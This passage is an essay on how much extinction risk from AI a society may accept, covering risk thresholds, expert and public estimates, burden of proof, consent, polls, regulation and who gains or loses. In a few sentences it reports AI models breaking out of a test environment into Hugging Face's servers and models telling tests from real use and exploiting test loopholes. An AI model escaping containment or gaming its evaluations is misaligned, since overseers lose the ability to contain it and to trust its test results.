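A society that has decided to build AI can still pay to reduce the danger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones values a life at the usual $10 million. At that value, each American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000).

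Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity in response, losing nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so similar spending could make sense. Jones admits the comparison has limits, because the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was exactly the right amount. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, but nobody knows how much safety a billion dollars of AI research would buy.

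Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. With no weight on future generations, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When he gave some weight to a number of future people equal to today's population, the share of runs with spending of at least 1% rose to 84%.

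These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that he is right. He gave every level of effectiveness from zero to 99% the same chance, but a shortage of good researchers could make the low values more likely. Even so, the result leaves a lot of room for error. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, while Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the whole world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has certainly grown since then, but it would need to be thousands of times higher to reach $300 billion.

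### Limits that people have used in practice

The physicists who worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere also needed a limit on the risk they would accept. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, gave the best-known one in an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959. According to Buck, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher than Compton's limit.

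Probably no one on the project calculated such a probability. The written analysis by three of its physicists compares how fast burning air would gain and lose energy, but includes no probability estimate. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, later insisted that ignition was impossible and that no probabilities were involved. Compton's figure is therefore good evidence of how cautious one leader thought he should be, but not of how dangerous the test was.

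Regulators set limits for less dramatic dangers. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive describes a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who face a risk for the wider good of society. Companies below these limits must still reduce the danger as far as is reasonably practicable.

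A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about ten times the British limit for workers and a hundred times the limit for the public, so AI companies would be breaking the British standard even if they endangered only their own staff. One of the lower estimates for AI, a 0.38% risk spread over the rest of the century, comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year and is within both limits.

The regulator sets a lower limit for the public than for workers, who are paid to face a danger and can look for another job. That difference also matters for AI, although its defenders could object that these rules are for factories and railways, which aren't expected to bring benefits as large as doubling the human lifespan. The limits also concern one person's chance of death. The regulator has a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an industrial accident that kills 50 people or more, but none for an accident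 that kills everyone.

### A small risk taken many times

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who later finished two years of safety work at OpenAI, proposed a more personal limit in *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023). He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

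The risk adds up if companies accept 2% for every new model, even though that sounds modest next to Jones's limits. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below half, to 49%, after 35 releases. Three companies that each released four major models a year would reach 35 releases in about three years. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each one could carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

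Aaronson was describing a risk to take once, in return for answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, and no single release provides those. A company that accepted a 2% risk with every release would be taking the full risk each time for a small part of the reward.

However, the risks may not be independent. Suppose the 2% is the probability that this kind of AI is dangerous at all, and that either every model would cause a catastrophe or none would. A safe first release would then show that later models were safe too, so the total risk would stay at 2% however many followed. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and full independence. A safe release is some evidence that the next one will be safe, but weak evidence if the next model is much more capable.

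What makes the danger grow also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's distinction between risk that accrues with progress and risk that accrues with time. If the danger comes from each advance in ability, a company can't reduce it by combining five small releases into one large one. If it comes from the time that dangerous systems spend running, it keeps growing even when companies release nothing new.

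### How large the risk is now

Estimates of the actual risk vary almost as widely as the limits. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

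Kauk asked 241 AI models the same question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers vary much less than the researchers', but this is not good evidence that they are right because, as Kauk points out, they probably reflect the same published estimates. The answers rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This could be because more capable models assess the danger better, or because developers train them differently.

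Experts surveyed in May and June 2026 thought AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe if it progressed faster. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports their estimates of the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. If progress up to 2030 is slow, the median estimate is 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the medians are 1% and 10%. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. If Amodei is right that progress has been drastically faster since the summer, the higher figures are more relevant than they seemed when the experts answered.

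Growiec and Prettner collect individual estimates of the risk that range from less than 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to more than 95%, for Yudkowsky. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 3%, but they have little reason to predict extinction because they wouldn't survive to earn points for being right. In September 2026, Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

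The table compares three of these estimates with several limits. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods and the researchers' figure includes permanent loss of power as well as extinction.

| Highest acceptable risk | Superforecasters: 0.38% | Median researcher: 5% | Hinton: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton: 0.0003% | too high | too high | too high |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1.5: 0.28% | too high | too high | too high |
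| Aaronson: 2% | acceptable | too high | too high |
| Jones, risk aversion 2, 10% growth: 4.9% | acceptable | too high | too high |
| Jones, the same with lives twice as long: 29% | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1: 45% | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Bostrom's simplest model: 97% | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

Raising the estimate from the superforecasters' 0.38% to Hinton's 10% changes the decision in only two of the seven rows. Whether the risk is 1% or 10% may therefore matter less than how much risk people would accept, unless their limit lies between the two. At Yudkowsky's estimate of 95%, only Bostrom's simplest model would still allow a launch.

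### Who has to prove what

Hinton added that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should therefore not use such figures at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), an essay they first published in 2024, they argue that the figures are guesses, since no tested method produces them. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify the restriction.

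An estimated probability of catastrophe carries no authority by itself, but the case for going ahead relies on numbers that are just as uncertain. Nobody has a tested method for estimating the chance that AI will double life expectancy or make the economy grow by 30% a year. If guesses can't justify stopping a company, they can't justify the company endangering eight billion people either. A restriction limits the developer's freedom, but a launch takes away other people's freedom to avoid the risk, which is why Hansson expects the developer to justify the launch.

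The risk could also be high even if estimates of it are unreliable. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is zero, and a 10% chance that Yudkowsky is right and it is 95%. Her overall estimate is 9.5%, which exceeds most of the limits in the table even though she thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this would let anyone influence policy by naming a high enough number. The official does need a reason to give Yudkowsky's view 10% of the weight and the alien forecast almost none. Evidence about AI systems could give her one, such as the incident in which models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers, but another survey of opinions would not.

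Such evidence may arrive too late. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

One way to deal with the dilemma is to require stronger evidence for decisions that could do more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that explanations matter most when a policy imposes heavy burdens. Letting inspectors into an AI company does little harm, so modest evidence of danger should be enough to require it. A permanent ban could hold back cures for decades and would need a much stronger case. So would launching a superintelligence, because it could kill everyone. Nobody can reverse extinction, whereas a government can lift a ban it comes to regret, though that would be too late for people who had died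 waiting for a cure.

There are also practical reasons to put most of the burden of proof on developers. They know more about their models than anyone else, they decide when to launch, and they profit if all goes well. The same reasons apply to drug companies, and patients don't have to prove that a medicine is dangerous.

It is less clear that an AI developer could meet such a demand. A company would need about 300 similar launches without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk per launch is below 1%. Tests before launch are safer, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. The physicists of 1945 could calculate whether burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it, but AI developers have no comparable theory of what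 a superintelligence would do. Without one, requiring developers to prove that the risk is below 1% would amount to a ban. If their critics instead had to prove that it is above 1%, almost any launch could go ahead.

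## Whether a whole society can consent

Suppose a developer proved that its next model carried less than a 1% risk of catastrophe. Someone would still have to decide whether 1% was low enough. Patients decide whether to accept the risk of surgery, and many critics of AI companies think the public should have a similar right.

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before any substantial treatment. Consent counts only if the patient knows the important facts, understands them, is capable of making the decision and agrees freely. She may refuse even after agreeing several times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons. His doctors must respect the refusal even if they all think he is wrong. One exception is a refusal that would seriously endanger other people.

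An AI developer would struggle to meet any of these conditions. It can't tell people the size of the risk, because nobody knows it. Most people have no training in the subject, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. People can hardly agree freely if they have no way to refuse, and a catastrophe would also kill those who said no.

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, adds that nearly everyone shares medicine's aim of health, but people argue about the aims of technology. When phone companies put up antennas for 3G, opponents complained that the old ones were good enough for messages and that the new ones were for addicts who wanted games. A government that asked people only about the risk of AI would leave out much of what they disagree about, including whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Asveld concludes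 that consent to technology needs a fuller procedure than consent to treatment, but that each individual's answer should be less decisive.

### A veto for everyone

If one refusal could stop a project, hardly any large project would go ahead. Even if only one person in a million objected to a new AI, that would be 8,000 people, any of whom could block it. According to *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, such a rule would create "a society of stalemates", in which a few objectors could block a factory that everyone else needed. The same rule would have stopped railways and power stations, so it gives no particular reason to stop AI, though opponents of superintelligence might welcome the result.

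The alternative is to go ahead despite some refusals. Häggström reports that Hansson would not call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström agrees that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit decisions about a whole society, but still thinks AI companies need the population's collective consent.

Group vetoes are a compromise between individual vetoes and majority rule. In some ethnically divided democracies, each community can block laws that threaten its vital interests. This can paralyse a government, so *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) proposes that a community should have to justify its veto in a way that is fair to all the others, rather than rely on its own view of its vital interests. Under a similar rule for AI, a poor country might block a launch because its people would share the danger but get none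 of the new medicine. It could not block one merely to protect its own AI companies. Someone would have to judge these reasons, though, and the countries that build AI would probably not accept a judge they didn't control.

### Consent by using the product

About one in four Americans uses a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). A developer could argue that these people have accepted the risk by using the product and agreeing to its terms. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* discusses this kind of implied consent for deliberately altering the climate, which would also affect everybody.

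People's behaviour can reveal which risks they accept. A skier could avoid breaking a leg by staying at home, so her choice to ski suggests that she thinks the fun is worth the risk. But someone who cancels her chatbot subscription is in just as much danger from superintelligence as before. Keeping it therefore shows that she finds it worth $20 a month, but not how much risk of extinction she would accept.

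Many people use AI and still dislike what it does to society. In an autumn 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 57% said it was bad for society (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). A person can consistently hold both views, just as a driver can vote for a lower speed limit without giving up her car.

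Consent by use also leaves out everyone who doesn't use the product. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, points out that a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has signed no agreement with the company, unlike the car's buyer.

A developer could also look for an equally dangerous technology that people already accept. Wong doubts that experts can measure such different dangers on one scale, and warns that the method would let whoever does the measuring decide for everyone else. When the danger is extinction, it is hard even to find a comparable technology. Nuclear weapons may be the closest, but very few people could vote on those either.

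### What a rational person would accept

A defender of development could instead say that people would agree if they thought it through. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and it is the easiest kind to obtain because it doesn't require asking anyone. Bostrom's calculations could support the claim that people would agree, since they describe a bet that would lengthen the average person's life.

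The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that hypothetical consent counts for much. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't justify making him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

The defender could answer that the man was ignorant on Monday, whereas the imaginary person who accepts the AI bet knows more than real people do. But then only the facts and reasons that persuade her could justify the launch, and her imaginary agreement adds no further justification. Wong raises a similar worry about geoengineering.

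It also matters which rational person we imagine. In the earlier example of a launch with a 10% risk, a patient with one year to live gained 35 expected years and a healthy child lost seven, so both could be rational and give opposite answers.

### Consent through elections

Wong, drawing on the work of Steve Rayner, notes that people tend to favour the kind of consent that matches their politics. Supporters of direct democracy want to ask everyone, while supporters of markets infer consent from what people buy. In a representative democracy, it may be enough that people accept the institutions that decide for them.

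Elected governments already make dangerous decisions, such as allowing nuclear power stations and going to war, and citizens who voted for the losing side have to live with the result. Green thinks that sending everyone a consent form for AI would be hopelessly impractical, and that elected officials should look after the public's interests instead. This is more promising than the other substitutes for individual consent because voters can remove a government that takes risks they dislike, though they would have to do so before a catastrophe happened.

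But an election victory doesn't give a government permission for everything it might do later. A party that wins on taxes and immigration has learned nothing about how much risk of extinction its voters would accept. Häggström therefore wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters know a lot about it, neither of which he saw in 2025. The American midterm elections of November 2026 came a little closer, because data centres featured prominently in major races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Yet a candidate can oppose a local data centre without taking a position on superintelligence. In a poll six weeks before the vote, 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, so many who wanted slower development may have had nobody to vote for.

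Equal votes could also seem unfair when some people have more to lose. Suppose that 60 members of a small society have ten years left to live and the other 40 have sixty. The older group hopes for a cure and votes for a launch, the younger group votes against, and the launch wins by 60 to 40. If each person had one vote for every remaining year of life, the launch would lose by 2,400 to 600. The older people could reply that they have the most to gain. If success would give each of them another 60 years and the younger people nothing, and those years counted too, the launch would win by 4,200 to 2,400. Giving each person one vote at least avoids a dispute over how to count possible losses and gains.

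A referendum would put the question more directly. Austria held one in 1978 on its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, after it had been built. A majority of 50.5% voted no, and the station never opened. A public can therefore refuse an expensive technology even when it is ready to use, and a government can obey. A referendum on superintelligence would have to come much earlier, because a finished system could be dangerous inside the company before its release.

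### People in other countries

Austria's vote against nuclear power could not stop its neighbours from using it. The Temelín nuclear power station in the Czech Republic, less than 100 kilometres from the Austrian border, started up in 2000 despite Austrian protests.

An American vote for superintelligence would impose a far greater danger on nearly everyone else. The United States has about 340 million of the world's eight billion people, so even if every American accepted the risk, they would be just over 4% of those exposed to it, and they would have no authority to impose it on a farmer in India.

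Governments expose foreigners to some risks without asking them, such as by allowing factories whose smoke drifts across a border, but international law limits this. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states must act against the threat of extinction from AI even while scientists disagree about its size, partly because of a principle that uncertainty does not excuse failing to prevent serious harm. If that is right, winning a referendum at home would not release a government from its duty to foreigners.

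In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". If a solid majority means 60%, 4.8 billion people would have to agree and 3.2 billion could still object. Children and people not yet born could not vote. No existing institution could hold such a vote. The United Nations General Assembly gives every country one vote whatever its size, and many of the governments that cast those votes never won a free election.

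A random sample would be easier to organise. In 2021 a lottery chose 100 people from around the world for a Global Assembly on climate change. A similar assembly of a thousand people could spend months questioning AI developers and their critics before it voted. Its members could agree only for themselves, so a yes vote would not mean everyone had consented. But their vote would be much better evidence of what informed people would accept than a philosopher's model or a company's guess.

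### What people say about AI

Pollsters have so far asked simpler questions. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Of those adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, about a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast" (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

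Other pollsters found much the same earlier in the year. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). At the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that majorities in every age group and among Democrats, Republicans and independents said "too quickly". Only 1% of respondents said "too slowly".

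Wording can change the results considerably. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a neutral answer if the pollster offers one. In one Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. But more people were negative than positive in all five surveys, so wording alone can't explain that result.

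The Pulse of NH reports that 33% of Americans in the ABC poll saw a "high risk" of extinction from the growth of AI. People might disagree about whether a 2% chance is high, so we can't tell from the answers how likely they think extinction is.

People in some other countries are much more positive. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 85% of respondents in China, 80% in India and 77% in Indonesia thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with about half in Japan and 38% in the United States (The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* (2026)). Heavy use doesn't seem to make countries more optimistic. Gallup found more fear for the future in wealthy countries with many daily users, a pattern it named the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026)).

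A world majority might therefore say yes where an American majority would say no. China, India, Indonesia and the United States together have about 3.5 billion people. If the Ipsos figures held for everyone in those countries, about 78% would see more benefits than drawbacks. That is weak evidence of how they would vote on superintelligence, because the question was about products and services, and Ipsos's online samples in poorer countries contain too many educated city-dwellers. But anyone who wants the world to decide has to accept that it might choose to go ahead.

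The Korea Times column argues that people in optimistic countries have not simply ignored the danger. Its evidence is that AI researchers educated in Asia give higher estimates of the risk than those educated in Europe or North America. But this is weak evidence about the public, since most people in China and India have probably never seen the researchers' estimates.

### Can a poll count as consent?

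None of these questions measures how much risk people would accept for a particular benefit. Researchers could learn more by describing an AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years and a 50% chance of giving each person ten extra years of healthy life. For someone with 40 years left, the average loss is about five months and the average gain about five years. Researchers could then raise the risk to 5% and 20% to find where people refuse, and ask whether they would rather wait ten years to halve the danger. The answers would also help settle the disagreement between Häggström and Decker, who make opposite guesses about what ordinary people would say.

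Even that survey would not count as permission. Respondents would be answering about a choice they didn't expect to face, and a patient who tells a pollster he would probably accept heart surgery has not agreed to an operation. Respondents would also be answering only for themselves, because nobody would have authorised them to decide for others.

Polls are better evidence of refusal than of consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood the facts. Although there is no time to correct him, his doctors may not strap him to the bed and operate. Unlike consent, a refusal usually counts even when it is uninformed. By that standard, a developer could not treat a favourable poll as consent, but an unfavourable one would be a good reason to doubt that people consent.

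People who say AI is moving "too fast" don't necessarily want it to stop, and their reasons may have nothing to do with extinction. A Minnesota truck driver told the pollsters' reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks and that he couldn't do anything to control what happened with AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Who decides in practice

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would give people like him some control. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Requiring public support is unusual, but the statement leaves open how much support would be enough, whose support counts and who would measure it. A government that wanted to go ahead could therefore cite a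 favourable poll in its own country.

In the United States, officials and companies make these decisions. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. A government can evidently stop a model when it wants to. The public had no say in either decision, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Voters can't hold officials to account for such a power if they don't know how officials are using it.

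Congress is considering more formal powers. According to Hashim and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and two other proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow. These measures would also help with models that companies never release.

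Any of these would give Americans an indirect say, since they elect the president and members of Congress who would oversee the regulator. People elsewhere would get some protection but no say. Congress could give the public a more direct role by making the regulator publish its evidence and answer objections before each approval, as American agencies often must when they write new rules.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits went to court instead, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings.

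A lawsuit requires the companies to answer some of the people they endanger, which neither the framework nor an opinion poll does. But California's Unfair Competition Law generally lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property, a requirement poorly suited to a complaint that everyone might die. If the nonprofits won, one court would have made a decision for the whole world, though a legislature could later reverse it.

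### The case for going ahead without asking

Plato thought that government, like medicine, was a job for people with the right skills. Someone who agrees with him could say that letting the public vote on superintelligence is like letting passengers vote on how to land an aircraft. One standard defence of democracy is the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows how a group can be right more often than its individual members. If 10,001 voters each have a 51% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

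However, if each voter has only a 49% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. On a technical question, such as whether a model could hide its abilities during a test, the public might well do worse than chance. Voters also read the same news and influence one another, so their mistakes don't cancel out as fully as the theorem assumes.

That is a good reason not to hold a referendum on the results of a safety test, but it doesn't show that experts should decide how much danger is acceptable. Asveld separates estimating a risk, where experts usually know more, from judging whether it is worth taking, which is a moral question. An engineer may know better than a farmer whether the risk is 1% or 10%, but she has no special knowledge of whether the farmer should accept it. Experts could publish their estimates and disagreements, and let the public decide how much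 risk to accept.

Defenders of development can also point out that electricity and the internet never needed the public's permission, and most people are glad to have them. Green writes that society has always treated technology as "innocent until proven guilty", but he thinks it can no longer do so. The old approach worked fairly well because people could see the harm and change course, as they did when governments banned leaded petrol, but they could not do that after extinction.

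Delay is the more serious drawback. If a superintelligence could prevent every death, waiting a year for a world vote would mean 62 million deaths it could have prevented. The Korea Times column warns that societies which resist a technology lose its benefits, citing China, where craft guilds blocked automation in cotton and silk until around 1900. Some economists think this is one reason China industrialised so late. But the guilds were protecting their own trades, whereas a general vote would also have included people who wanted cheaper cloth. A vote on AI also need not delay anything if people hold it while researchers are still working on safety, because a careful developer would have to wait for that research anyway.

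A majority could still vote no and leave a dying minority without a cure they wanted. That would be a terrible loss for them, but even in medicine, the right to consent doesn't entitle patients to any treatment they choose. A patient can refuse a kidney transplant but can't demand the next available kidney ahead of everyone else on the waiting list, and he has even less claim to a cure that might kill other people.

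## Who would gain and who would lose

A vote can settle who decides, but the people in danger may still not be the people who would benefit. The table sorts nine groups by the three roles in Hansson's ethical risk analysis. The groups overlap, since an investor may be old and a user may lose her job to AI.

| Group | Do they decide? | Would they benefit if AI succeeded? | What could they lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
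| Founders | Yes | Yes, with wealth and influence on top | Their lives and fortunes |
| Investors | Mostly no | Yes, through profits | Their lives and the price of their shares |
| Staff | A little | Yes, through pay and shares | Their lives and jobs |
| Users | No | Yes | Their lives |
| Workers AI may displace | No | Only if the gains reach them | Their lives and wages |
| Citizens of countries without leading labs | No | Uncertain | Their lives |
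| The old and sick | No | Yes, greatly if AI can cure them | Their few remaining years |
| Children | No | Greatly if lives become much longer, otherwise less | Most of a lifetime |
| Future people | No | Yes, if they exist | Any chance of existing |

In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) apply Hansson's method to services that process cryptocurrency payments. They worry about people who make the decisions and benefit from them without a comparable share of the danger, because such people have a reason to gamble at others' expense. AI founders don't fit that description in the case of human extinction, which would kill them too, but they come closer to it in smaller disasters. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test that OpenAI had chosen to run.

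Ishmaev and colleagues are also concerned about people who face the danger and get no benefit. Most users of AI are better off, since they get some benefit, but they have no say. Ishmaev and colleagues think this can be a good bargain for users, though they still object to the way others made the decision. They see little difference between someone who gets nothing and someone who gets a tiny benefit but could suffer a huge loss. A farmer whose only gain from AI is a slightly better weather forecast would be in the second position.

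Operators of 111 of the 129 payment services examined could change the software instantly, before users had time to withdraw their money. A compulsory waiting period before changes take effect would give users that time. It would not help people who object to a superintelligence, because they have nowhere to go to escape it.

### Why the old, the sick and the poor might want speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that no launch date is best for everyone. An old or sick person may die while waiting for a safer launch, and a person living in misery has less to lose and more to gain. He concludes that, other things being equal, such people should want superintelligence sooner than healthy, comfortable people should.

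In his simple life-expectancy model, age makes the most difference to the risk a person should accept when success would add few years of life. Suppose a seventy-year-old has 5 years left and a twenty-year-old has 60. If success would give each of them 1,400 years, the older person should accept any risk below about 99.6% (1 − 5/1,400), and the younger any risk below about 95.7% (1 − 60/1,400). If success would add only 20 years, the limits fall to 80% (1 − 5/25) and 25% (1 − 60/80).

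| | 1,400 years after success | 20 extra years after success |
|---|---|---|
| Seventy-year-old with 5 years left | 99.6% | 80% |
| Twenty-year-old with 60 years left | 95.7% | 25% |

The gap between them grows from about 4 percentage points to 55. Both would accept a 40% risk for the larger prize, but only the older person would accept it for the smaller one. Older and younger people would therefore disagree only mildly about whether to launch at all if the medicine is miraculous, but severely if it is merely good.

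They would disagree about timing even if the prize were 1,400 years of life. If the risk is 50% today and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, then under Bostrom's timing formula the older person should launch immediately and the younger one should wait almost 13 years. The older person would have only about an 8% chance of surviving that wait. A real twenty-year-old should wait even longer, because the model assumes she has a 1-in-60 chance of dying each year, which is much higher than the actual risk at her age.

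Poor countries complicate the argument because their populations are young. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller, but Bostrom says it doesn't disappear, so poor people still have less time to wait on average. However, a healthy ten-year-old in Malawi has far more years to lose than an eighty-year-old in Switzerland.

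Yet most old people in the YouGov poll thought AI was advancing too quickly. Bostrom notes that people may disagree about how dangerous AI is, care about their grandchildren, or misunderstand their own interests, which could explain this result. But if any of these does explain it, we can't use the model to predict what old people would choose for themselves.

### Giving priority to the worse off

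Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, so they would rather help a poor person than a rich one when both would benefit equally. Bostrom argues that this extra weight makes the best launch date earlier, because the worse off have less to lose and, if they are old or sick, less time to wait.

Suppose success would add 20 years and the risk is 40%. A launch raises the seventy-year-old's life expectancy from 5 years to 15 and lowers the twenty-year-old's from 60 to 48. Together they lose two years, so if every year counts equally, the launch should not go ahead. If the older person's years count double, the gain of 10 years counts as 20 and outweighs the loss of 12.

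This calculation treats the older person as worse off because of their situation before the launch. But if the launch kills both people, the older one will have lived 70 years and the younger only 20. We could instead give priority based on the total length of each person's life by adding up the square roots of their total years, so that a year added to a short life counts for more than a year added to a long one. The highest acceptable risk for the pair is then 31%, compared with 38% if all years count equally and 46% if the older person's remaining years count double. Concern for the worse off can therefore be a reason for caution. With 1,400 years on offer, however, all three limits are above 90%.

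Bostrom considers several ways to decide who is worse off in length of life:

- If it is the person with fewer years left, priority goes to the old and the launch comes sooner. By this measure, the eighty-year-old in Switzerland is worse off than the child in Malawi, even if he is rich and she is hungry.
- If it is the person who has lived fewer years so far, priority goes to the young. Bostrom rejects this measure. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that lets them live to 50, and he sees no reason to favour the ten-year-old for the only dose.
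- If it is the person whose whole life will be shorter, the launch comes sooner in rich countries. People who are now around 80 may have the shortest total lives there, because younger people can expect decades of medical progress. Bostrom finds the result unclear for poor countries, where many infants die.

He also notices a small effect in the other direction. If old people's interests count for more, so does their concern for their children and grandchildren, who would mostly benefit from a later launch.

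### Whether seventy years are enough

Some people think that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, and he accepts that on this view it would be best to wait significantly longer for advanced AI.

The strictest form of this view gives no weight to years after seventy, which reverses the result for anyone who would reach seventy anyway. The twenty-year-old has 50 years left that count. A launch can't add to them but could take them all away, so she should refuse any risk. The seventy-year-old has nothing to gain from living longer and nothing to lose from dying sooner.

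The reversal is less complete if AI also makes life better, or if later years count a little. If success made each year twice as good, the twenty-year-old would accept a risk of up to 50% even on the strict view. If life were no better but each year after seventy counted a tenth as much as earlier ones, she would accept a risk of up to about 72% to live 1,400 more years. The most she would accept for 20 extra years would fall from 25% to about 4%.

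Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness, pain and loneliness that often accompany it. Someone restored to youthful health, with healthy friends and family, would have as much reason to go on living at 100 as at 30. In the study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged eighty or over, people who made decisions for the patients underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. A year later, the surviving patients were even less willing to give up some of their remaining time for better health. This is good evidence against the full-cup view, though it doesn't show how people would value their five-hundredth year.

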